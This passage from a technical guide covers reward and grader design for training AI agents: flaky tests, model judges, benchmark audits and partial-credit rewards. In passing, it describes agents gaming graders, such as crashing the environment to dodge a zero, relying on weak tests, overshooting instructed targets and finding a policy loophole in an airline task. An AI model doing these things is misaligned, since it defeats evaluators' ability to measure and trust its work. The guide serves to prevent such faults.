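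The final success rate changed only slightly at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the model did clearly worse on every measure in the failure-free test. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent errors kept the agent from completing enough successful plans to learn from.

The example episodes used to prepare the models averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of episodes would contain at least one error if 5% of calls failed, and about 62% if 10% failed. The model therefore tolerated a good deal of disruption. But the experiment covers only one model size and one kind of error, and the agent could see from the error message what had gone wrong. A tool that returned old data without any warning might do more damage at the same rate.

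The environment should log its own failures separately from the agent's mistakes. If a database outage interrupts an episode, the developer should rerun it rather than record a 0. If the agent caused the failure, for instance by using up all the memory, the developer should record the 0. Otherwise the agent could avoid a bad score by crashing the environment.

### Testing the grader by replay

After the agent and the environment, the remaining source of variation is the grader. In coding tasks the usual cause is a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. They are a particular concern when an AI agent writes the grader. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automated scan flagged tests by AI agents as potentially flaky about 1.4 times as often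 as tests by people, mainly because of random values and file access. The scan looked for suspicious code patterns, so not every flagged test would fail.

Floating-point rounding can make even a simple weighted sum inconsistent. The earlier customer table example used weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding them in that order gives a perfect episode a score of 0.9999999999999999, while adding them in reverse gives exactly 1. If the program counts only a score of exactly 1 as a success, whether a perfect episode passes depends on the order of the checks. The designer can avoid this by awarding 6, 3 and 1 points and dividing the total by 10, or by accepting any score within a tiny tolerance of 1.

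A replay test checks for all of these faults at once. The developer stores one finished episode, including the final state and the trajectory, and grades it many times. Every score must be the same. The test takes little compute because no agent has to run. Each replay should start the grader in a new process, because the order of a Python set can change each time Python starts. It also helps to vary conditions that shouldn't affect the score, such as database row order, time zone and machine load.

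A few replays can miss a rare fault. If a check wrongly fails 5% of the time, ten replays of a correct episode will all pass about 60% of the time. It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Ding and colleagues replayed the grading of 1,929 stored code changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and records how each version scores. They graded each change six times, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two changes, both for the same task, got verdicts that varied between runs or with processing power.

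Another 23 changes got the same verdict all six times, but it contradicted the archived one. Nine of these depended on a web address that the offline replay couldn't reach, and seven on a later revision to the list of required tests. The other seven had no clear explanation and matched the archive again on a second machine. Rebuilding the containers from newer images altered the majority verdict on 16 changes.

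Repeating a grade on one machine therefore found far fewer problems than comparing the grade with an older result. A developer should keep a set of stored episodes with their scores and replay them whenever the grader, its packages or the hardware changes. In this case the same version of the agent ranked first throughout, but it solved 100 tasks and the runner-up solved 87, and a lead of one or two tasks would have been less secure.

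### When a language model does the grading

Some qualities are hard to check with code, such as whether the customer report explains the merges clearly. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible and language models where the task needs judgment or flexibility. A model judge is better when the only available code check is repeatable but often wrong. Sometimes a model can do just part of the grading. On TravelPlanner, Wu and colleagues had a language model turn each written itinerary into structured data, which ordinary code then checked against the budget and other rules. The model doesn't judge the plan, though a conversion mistake can still change the score.

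Judges are fairly repeatable at temperature 0. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a judge marked 1,151 physics questions five times and gave 89–93% of them the same mark every time. Most of the others varied by one point, and the larger differences tended to come from multi-step questions with partial credit. Scores vary more at higher temperatures. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an answer's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, although the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three.

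Averages over many answers are much steadier than single scores. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, a judge at temperature 0.7 scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got different scores on different runs, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017. The noise can matter with smaller samples. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judgments ten times on 200 examples per task and found uncertainty about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

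Training is more sensitive to random variation in the judge's scores because GRPO uses each episode's score individually. When episodes would otherwise tie, this variation alone determines their advantages.

A developer can reduce the variation by setting the temperature to 0, fixing the exact model version and averaging several judgments. If the errors are independent, averaging four judgments halves the noise. Anthropic recommends clear rubrics, a separate judge for each quality, and an "Unknown" option for when the judge lacks the information to decide. It also advises checking the judge's scores closely against those of human experts.

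The human check matters because a judge can consistently make the same mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that compared pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeatability. But when shown every pair in both orders, they favoured one position in about 69% and 62.5% of comparisons respectively, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Asking for a verdict in both orders exposes this bias, whereas repeating the question in one order doesn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, likewise notes that repetition makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

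How the formula uses the judge's verdict also determines how much an inconsistent verdict can change the score. If report clarity has a weight of 0.1, a changed verdict moves the customer-table score by at most 0.1, but if clarity is a gate, the same change can move an otherwise perfect episode from 1 to 0. A developer who wants to track clarity but doesn't trust the judge enough to train on its verdicts can record them without including them in the reward.

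## Making the score fair to every valid solution

A grader can give a solution the same score on every run and still be wrong. Suppose the grader for the customer table stores one correct finished table and fails any agent whose table differs from it. The agent may choose which of two customer numbers survives each merge, so ten merges allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, correct tables, and the grader rejects all but one of them.

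A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a solution that does the task, and a false acceptance when it passes one that doesn't. For example, a grader that only counted rows would falsely accept an agent that deleted ten records at random, because the expected 90 would remain.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill under test. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes the agent if and only if it solved the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to assess ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

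For graders that compare final states, the checklist requires the reference to cover every state a successful agent could reach. The customer-table grader can meet this requirement by checking that one record remains from each pair, with either of the pair's two old numbers, instead of comparing whole tables.

### Why graders reject valid work

Graders often enforce a requirement that the agent never saw. Anthropic warns about tasks that tell the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one particular place, a problem that an audit of Terminal-Bench had found. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes another Terminal-Bench task in which the grader required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention.

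Coding benchmarks are prone to this because their builders usually take a finished change from a public project, along with the tests its developers wrote for that change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In a task from Pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developers introduced. The task description doesn't include that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

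Numerical answers cause trouble when the grader expects more precision than the task calls for. Anthropic describes a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The case comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers and reproduce the results. Its creators had tried to allow for small differences. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

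$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

or about five standard deviations either way. That is generous for noisy results. But if all three runs agree exactly, $s$ is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a correct answer with a tiny rounding difference fails. A minimum width would prevent this, although every increase in width also lets in more wrong answers.

A grader can also contradict the instructions. According to Anthropic, several tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Agents that stopped at the target as instructed, including Claude models, lost points, while agents that ignored it could pass. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its task suite, removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because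 the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the tasks.

Other checks go out of date. OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, used live websites, and its graders checked for particular elements on their pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They put the resulting loss for one leading open-source agent at 28 percentage points on those 46 tasks, which is the most it could have lost, since the broken tasks make up about 28% of the set.

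The answer key may be wrong. τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations, including 50 for an airline. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26. Some of the excluded tasks had the wrong passenger details in the key, and others required the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy prohibited it.

Model judges also reject correct answers. Anthropic rewrote the judge's prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, to prevent this. When Anthropic regraded stored GPT-5 transcripts with the new prompt, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. The increase doesn't prove that the new prompt is more accurate, because the score would also rise if the judge accepted more wrong answers. Telling the two apart requires checking the judge's verdicts against human ones.

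### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Anthropic mentions both grading bugs and a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the two effects separately. Replacing the benchmark creators' scaffold with Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grading, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The scaffold change therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

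The corrections covered nine tasks. On eight, the creators checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked them correct. They removed the ninth because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

These faults had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so they produced few correct answers that the grader could wrongly reject. Stronger agents also solved tasks by slightly different methods than the creators had expected, and the grader marked the results wrong.

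Reviewing only an agent's failures can only raise its score, because the review can find false rejections but not false acceptances. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a hand-checked result. Its automatic score of 77.8% is the one to compare with the other entries.

### A disputed flight change

People sometimes disagree about whether an agent's solution was valid. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark's expected response is a refusal. But the policy also let passengers in any class change cabin and allowed flight changes in the higher classes, so Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, and the grader marked this as a failure.

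Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, and *Demystifying evals* calls it better for the user. However, the model's system card reports that this behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, and that it disappeared once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a modification. The task's wording was therefore at fault, because it supported two reasonable verdicts. Anthropic's own standard for a good task is that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes.

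Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which also fixed other problems, and sent it to the benchmark's authors.

| Airline tasks | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 70% | 63% |
| Corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original tasks. After the corrections, they were ten points apart and Sonnet 4.5 no longer led Opus 4.1. Anthropic's newest model gained the most from Anthropic's own corrections, so an independent review of those changes would be useful. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models.

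### Why graders accept wrong work

The checklist study found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Those tasks include impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success. That is the right outcome, but an agent can reach it without reading the rules. WebArena, the predecessor of *WebArena-Pro*, had a similar fault in its model judge, which accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and loose text matching led WebArena to overstate performance by 1.4 to 5.2%.

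Too few tests have the same effect in coding tasks. KernelBench tests GPU programs on random numbers, but it always used the same array shapes and memory layouts. Programs that would have failed on other layouts passed, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes. Those passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

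A formula can also fail to penalize errors. *Veritas* (2026) examined a biology grader that was supposed to measure precision, the share of the agent's listed genes that are correct. The grader calculated this only over genes in the answer key, so wrong genes did not lower the score.

*Veritas* looked for false acceptances by running deliberately defective solutions through the official graders. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, it removed one block from the correct code change.

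| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What the grader accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | a near-miss in 33 tasks, and no action at all, on the database comparison, in 24 |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | the correct change minus one block |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | a corrupted output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 (4%) | a corrupted output |

The percentages depend on how subtle the planted defects were, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. They are also minimums, because a grader that caught these defects might miss others.

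Human reviewers reject many changes that pass the tests, but they judge more than whether the code works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some rejections were for broken functionality, which means the tests had falsely accepted those changes. Others were for poor style, which the tests aren't meant to measure.

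### Audits of whole benchmarks

After reviewing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired that benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* and *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined two generations of Terminal-Bench.

| Audit | Tasks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, all ones that OpenAI's o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs | at least six engineers reviewed each task | 59.4% flawed: 35.5% with tests tied to one implementation, 18.8% with tests for unstated features, 5.1% other |
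| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731, of which an automated filter flagged 286 for review | AI agents investigated and a researcher decided; separately, five engineers reviewed each task | 27.4% broken according to the agent-assisted review, 34.1% according to the engineers |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | the same 731 | methods included a model comparing instructions with tests, and a model judging the failures of four agents | 391 repaired and 89 removed, together 66% |
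| *Benchmarks as Software*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | the whole benchmark | a new audit plus defects found earlier | 28 tasks, about a third, needed repair |
| *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Terminal-Bench 3 | 125 that no agent had honestly solved | runs of the reference solution and of an empty one, plus the agents' records | 47 needed repair or exclusion, or remained unresolved |

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

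Estimates of how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty differ mainly because the auditors counted different things. The 66% includes every task that received a repair, while OpenAI counted only those it considered broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, counted only tasks that were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, and found 15–24%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

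In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 57% of the 28 faulty tasks had a grader that didn't match the instructions. Outside changes, such as new package versions, had affected 43%, and resource limits were a problem in 29%. (A task could have several faults.)

A zero success rate is a good reason to inspect a task. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many trials. The Terminal-Bench 3 results don't quite support this, because most of the tasks that no agent had honestly solved were apparently just hard. Of those 125 tasks, 78 had a working reference solution and passed the validity checks.

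METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that SWE-bench Verified's tests had rejected, and found valid changes for only 1 of 27 issues. This result differs from OpenAI's audit partly because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. An agent can still fail a badly tested task because its solution is wrong. METR's sample is also small enough to be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

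### How false rejections cap the score

Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which an agent really solves the task. Let $\beta$ be the share of valid solutions that the grader rejects, and $\alpha$ the share of invalid ones that it accepts. The expected success rate is

$$S = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

A perfect agent has $p=1$ and scores $1-\beta$. With 10% false rejections, no agent can expect to score above 90%, however good it is.

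The two errors affect weak and strong agents differently. If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, an agent that solves 20% of tasks scores 22%, while one that solves 90% scores 81.5%. False acceptances more than offset false rejections for the weak agent, which is another reason why false rejections attract little attention until agents improve.

When every check must pass, valid work is more likely to be rejected on long tasks. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejects 1% of valid work, independently of the others, about 24% of perfect episodes fail ($1-0.99^{27} \approx 0.24$).

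The calculation caps SWE-bench Verified scores at 83.6% if no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, which left less than three points for legitimate improvement. However, some models did pass such tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Gains near or above the cap may therefore reflect memorisation more than programming ability.

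SWE-Bench Pro shows the same thing more clearly. If 27.4% of the tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, but OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%. Broken tasks with overly lenient tests explain part of the difference, but counting them as passable raises the cap only to about 75–77%, depending on whether one uses the engineers' labels or the agent-assisted review's. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with strict tests or misleading instructions, presumably by guessing or remembering the missing detail.

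### What false rejections teach in training

Random false rejections mostly slow training. If a grader rejected a random tenth of valid episodes, valid solutions would still earn 0.9 on average while invalid ones earned 0, and the errors would even out over many groups. A deterministic grader that wrongly rejects one kind of valid solution does so every time, so the agent learns to avoid that kind.

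Suppose the designer of the grader that stores a single finished table kept the lower customer number in every pair. Eight agents attempt the task under a sparse reward. Six merge everything correctly, three keeping the lower numbers and three the higher ones, and the other two damage the table. Only the three that kept the lower numbers receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0. GRPO therefore gives those three an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77. Training makes the correct episodes with higher numbers less probable, penalizing them exactly as much as the two that damaged the table.

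Keeping the lower number is a harmless habit, but an agent trained on the METR tasks would learn a worse one, because it would score higher by going past the target in its instructions than by stopping there. In other work, it might then go past limits that users had good reason to set.

When a grader checks for a hidden requirement, the agent can learn nothing, or learn something useless. If none of eight agents in the Pylint task guesses the function name in the tests, the group has no effect on training. If one guesses `get_annotation`, the update mainly reinforces a lucky guess, even if all eight fixed the problem. An agent might also learn to cover several possibilities at once, for example by saving its script in every folder the grader might check.

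False acceptances reward incomplete work just as systematically, and an agent may come to rely on the weak tests deliberately. A designer who loosens a check to stop false rejections should therefore test the new version on both known wrong and known correct solutions.

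## Paying for success only or for progress as well

Even when a grader scores finished work fairly, the developer still has to decide whether to reward partial success. The customer-table grader can distinguish an agent that merged eight pairs from one that merged none, but the developer could still reward only perfect tables. Researchers usually call this a choice between sparse and dense reward. However, "dense" can refer to two kinds of reward, which solve different problems.

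### Two meanings of "dense"

A reward can be dense because it has many levels between failure and success, or because it comes many times during an episode. Either property can occur without the other, so the customer task could use any of four rewards:

| | Pass or fail | Many levels |
|---|---|---|
| One number, at the end | Sparse reward: 1 for a perfect table and report, otherwise 0 | Partial credit: 0.8 for eight merged pairs |
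| A number for each step | The final 1, divided among the steps that led to it | Step reward: 0.1 at each correct merge |

Papers often call a reward "dense" even when the agent receives it only once per episode. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call their reward a "dense process reward" but give it as a single number at the end, and they explain that only the grading is dense. Wu and colleagues also use "dense" for a reward given once per episode.

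Finer grading helps an algorithm compare whole episodes, while rewarding individual steps helps it work out which actions produced the result, a problem known as credit assignment. A score of 0.8 shows that an episode went better than one that scored 0.2, but not which of its 40 steps made the difference.

### What success-only reward costs

If an agent succeeds at each of $n$ independent stages with probability $p$, its chance of completing the whole task is $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$ and GRPO groups of eight episodes:

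| Stages | Chance of full success | Groups with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |

Under a sparse reward, the model learns nothing from a group with no successful episode. In a 40-stage task, that would waste about nine groups in ten, even though the average episode completes 36 stages. Partial credit for each stage would almost always produce different scores within a group, because the chance that all eight episodes complete the same number of stages is less than one in 100,000.

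These figures are only a guide, but they show why success-only reward can work well on short tasks and fail on longer ones that need the same skills.

### When a slightly better failure counts as much as a success

Partial credit breaks ties, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward counts as much as a large one. Suppose four agents attempt a difficult customer table. Three merge nothing and the fourth merges one of the ten pairs, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The fourth episode gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the fourth agent had completed the whole task for a reward of 1.

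This is useful when no agent can finish the task yet, because the model gets a full-strength update towards its first correct merge. But if the extra 0.1 came from a check that the agent passed by luck, the update reinforces the agent's actions just as strongly. An agent may also learn to collect partial credit instead of finishing the task.

Partial credit also changes which episodes the algorithm treats as good. In the next group, two agents merge two pairs each, one merges eight pairs and one finishes the task. The last two columns use the formula from *TheAgentCompany*, which reserves half the score for completion.

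| Episode | Sparse reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage | Half reserved for completion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.98 | 0.1 | −0.82 |
| Two pairs | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.98 | 0.1 | −0.82 |
| Eight pairs | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.70 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Complete | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.26 | 1 | +1.63 |

A sparse reward makes the eight correct merges less probable. Partial credit makes them more probable, but it also reinforces whatever led the agent to stop two pairs short. Reserving half of the score for full success happens to neither reinforce nor discourage the episode in this group. In a group without a success, the reserve has no effect, because it halves every reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving.

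Without that division, the advantage of the best episode would be 0.075 in the group with one merged pair and 0.75 in the group with one success, so the success would count ten times as much.

### Four rewards on TravelPlanner

Wu and colleagues directly compared levels of grading in TravelPlanner, whose grader checks a finished itinerary against two sets of rules. Eight rules are common sense, such as not repeating restaurants or inventing hotels. The others come from the user's request, such as a budget or a ban on flights. For each set, the grader records the share of rules the plan meets and whether it meets all of them. A plan succeeds only if it meets every rule in both sets.

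The researchers built four rewards from these results:

- SUM adds everything together: both shares, both all-rules-met results and overall success.
- MACRO leaves out the shares. A plan earns 1 for satisfying one complete set of rules and 3 for satisfying both, since it then also earns the point for success.
- SUCCESS gives 1 for a fully successful plan and 0 for any other.
- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training tasks, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

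All four rewards come once, at the end of an episode, so the experiment tests the grading method, not the timing of rewards. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,198 successful example episodes, then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, with a group size of eight. They tested planning on 1,000 new tasks. To see whether the training affected other abilities, they measured average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool.

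| | Planning success, 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Factual questions, 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| SUM | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| MACRO | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| SUCCESS | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

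Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need a curriculum, that the 7B model does best with the finest grading, and that success-only reward is never the best choice. Their results support these conclusions only weakly. Success-only reward was within 1.1 points of the best reward at 1.5B, 3.3 at 3B and 1.9 at 7B, and it came second at two of the three sizes. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 60% is about two points.

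The results table also gives only one figure for each combination, with no spread across repeated training runs. Other experiments suggest that the variation between runs could be as large as most of the gaps. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, trained a 7B model with GRPO three times on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

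Success-only reward probably did so well here because the models could already complete some tasks. The 7B model started with a success rate of 19.7%. At that rate, about 83% of groups would contain at least one success if all tasks were equally hard.

The choice of training tasks made a much bigger difference. With the 3B model and the CURRICULUM reward, training only on hard tasks gave 25.9% success, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. Partial credit in the early passes didn't make up for the lack of tasks the model could complete. A developer whose model succeeds too rarely should therefore try adding easier tasks before designing a more elaborate reward.

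Finer grading improved what it directly rewarded. At 7B, 87.4% of plans met all the common-sense rules after training with SUM, compared with 78.3% with SUCCESS. The gap in full success was only 1.9 points because many plans that met those rules still broke one of the user's requirements.

The effect on other tasks is harder to interpret. At 7B, SUM lowered average accuracy on factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, with a drop on all seven sets. Accuracy on one set, Bamboogle, fell by 16 points, which accounts for nearly half of the average loss. Wu and colleagues think overly dense rewards fit the model too closely to travel planning. But SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered the average, to 38.7%, while MACRO, which is between the two in density, raised it slightly. SUM also improved accuracy on these questions at both smaller model sizes. The results are a good reason to test a trained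 agent on other tasks, but they don't show that finer grading causes the drop in accuracy.

### One reward point per passed check

T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, trained to work in a Linux terminal. Each training task has a hidden test program that reports separately on several requirements. If $P$ checks pass, the reward is

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

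The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20, whatever the task. The median task has four checks and about 90% have 20 or fewer, but the largest has about 35, so the reward can exceed 1. Yang and colleagues chose a count over a percentage because they had given harder tasks more checks, each meant to represent a similar amount of work. Passing half the checks therefore earns 0.5 on a task with 20 checks but only 0.1 on a task with four.

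As a result, a perfect solution to the median task earns only 0.2, less than a half-finished solution to a task with 20 checks. The fallback rule makes the scale more uneven. If the detailed report is missing, the program gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a reporting fault can raise a small task's reward to five times its normal value. Such faults may be fairly rare, since 93% of the sampled tasks produced the report.

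With GRPO, it would not matter whether the reward was a count or a percentage, because all episodes in a group attempt the same task and the divisor cancels. Yang and colleagues used PPO, with one episode per task and a critic. In their set-up, an action's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the action. If the critic predicts 0.35 at the start and 0.60 once the agent has found the bug, but the episode ends at 0.50, the first actions get an advantage of +0.15 and those right after the discovery get −0.10. A single final reward can therefore give steps different credit if the critic predicts well.

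The researchers also tried GRPO with the same reward. It solved 51.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10. They attribute GRPO's lower score to groups of attempts that all earned the same reward, the single advantage shared by every action in an attempt, and the need to run each task several times. The trial was too short to show what score GRPO would have reached with more training.

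With partial credit, PPO raised the success rate from 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 64.0% at the best checkpoint. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward raised it only from 43.8% to 47.2%. But the two runs also used different tasks, starting models and methods for keeping training stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the two rewards with everything else equal, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

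Partial credit was also a poor guide to when to stop training. The average reward levelled off at about 0.35 after 50 steps, but the benchmark score later rose from about 55–57% to 64.0%, so stopping at that plateau would have missed the best model.

Finally, an agent can learn from partial credit only if the grader scores the episode. To save time, the training system started more episodes than it needed and cancelled the slowest. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561. Hard tasks tend to take longest, so the system probably discarded many of the episodes for which partial credit is most useful.

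### What rewarding each step adds

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) compares finer grading with step-by-step reward. The method lists the intermediate results in one reference solution. It then divides the agent's episode into segments and, after each one, rewards any increase in the number of those results the agent has reached. An agent that reaches the final answer by another route gets credit for all the results it skipped. With this rule, the researchers can prove that the best behaviour is the same as under success-only reward, as long as full success is achievable.

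They also analysed how the learning signal changes with task length. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average training update with the random variation around it. They assume the agent reaches each intermediate result with probability $p$ once it has everything that result depends on. The last column shows what happens when a task grows from 10 to 40 stages with $p = 0.9$.

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio changes in proportion to | From 10 to 40 stages |
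|---|---|---|
| Success only | $p^{n/2}$ | falls to about a fifth |
| Partial credit at the end | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | halves |
| Step reward, each stage depending on the last | a constant | stays the same |
| Step reward, independent stages | $\sqrt{n}$ | doubles |

Noise falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so making up for a fall to one fifth takes about 24 times as many episodes. Partial credit at the end does much better, but it still combines all the stages into one score. If an agent handles the third customer pair well and makes mistakes on six others, the low total counts against its work on the third pair. A step reward for that pair prevents this.

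In a simulated task, Fu and colleagues needed more than 12 million attempts to observe one full success. At that rate, no practical GRPO group would be large enough for a model to learn from a success-only reward.

Their experiment on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems, separates grading from timing. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems of three lengths, measured by $n$, the number of steps from the given facts to the answer. For the progress rewards, a Gemini model judged how many intermediate results each attempt had reached.

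| Reward | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Success only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress reward for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, partial credit did best and segment rewards did slightly worse than success-only reward. At 16 steps, finer grading accounted for most of the improvement, and segment rewards added another eight points. At 24 steps, finer grading alone gave no benefit, while segment rewards doubled the success rate. These results fit the theory that credit assignment matters more as tasks get longer.

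Results also depend on what the reward measures. When the judge rewarded segments for logical consistency, the success rate was 32.9% at 8 steps and 7.5% at 16. An argument can be correct at every line without getting closer to the answer.

The gains on competition mathematics were less consistent. The method scored 53.5% on the 2025 AIME problems, below GRPO's 56.0%, and 37.9% on the 2025 HMMT problems, above GRPO's 35.4%. Fu and colleagues note that they have not yet tested the method on larger models or on longer agent tasks such as coding.

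### Estimating step rewards without hand labels

For the customer table, the environment can calculate a step reward by counting correctly merged pairs after each action. A research question offers nothing similar to count. After six searches, the agent may be close to the answer or completely lost, and having people label every step would be slow and expensive. Several recent methods instead estimate each step's value from information the training system already has.

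*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to measure progress. The agent searches a collection of documents, opens pages and looks for text within them. The training system has the answer but doesn't show it to the agent. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the episode so far and assigns a probability to the correct answer. That probability should rise if the agent has found useful evidence.

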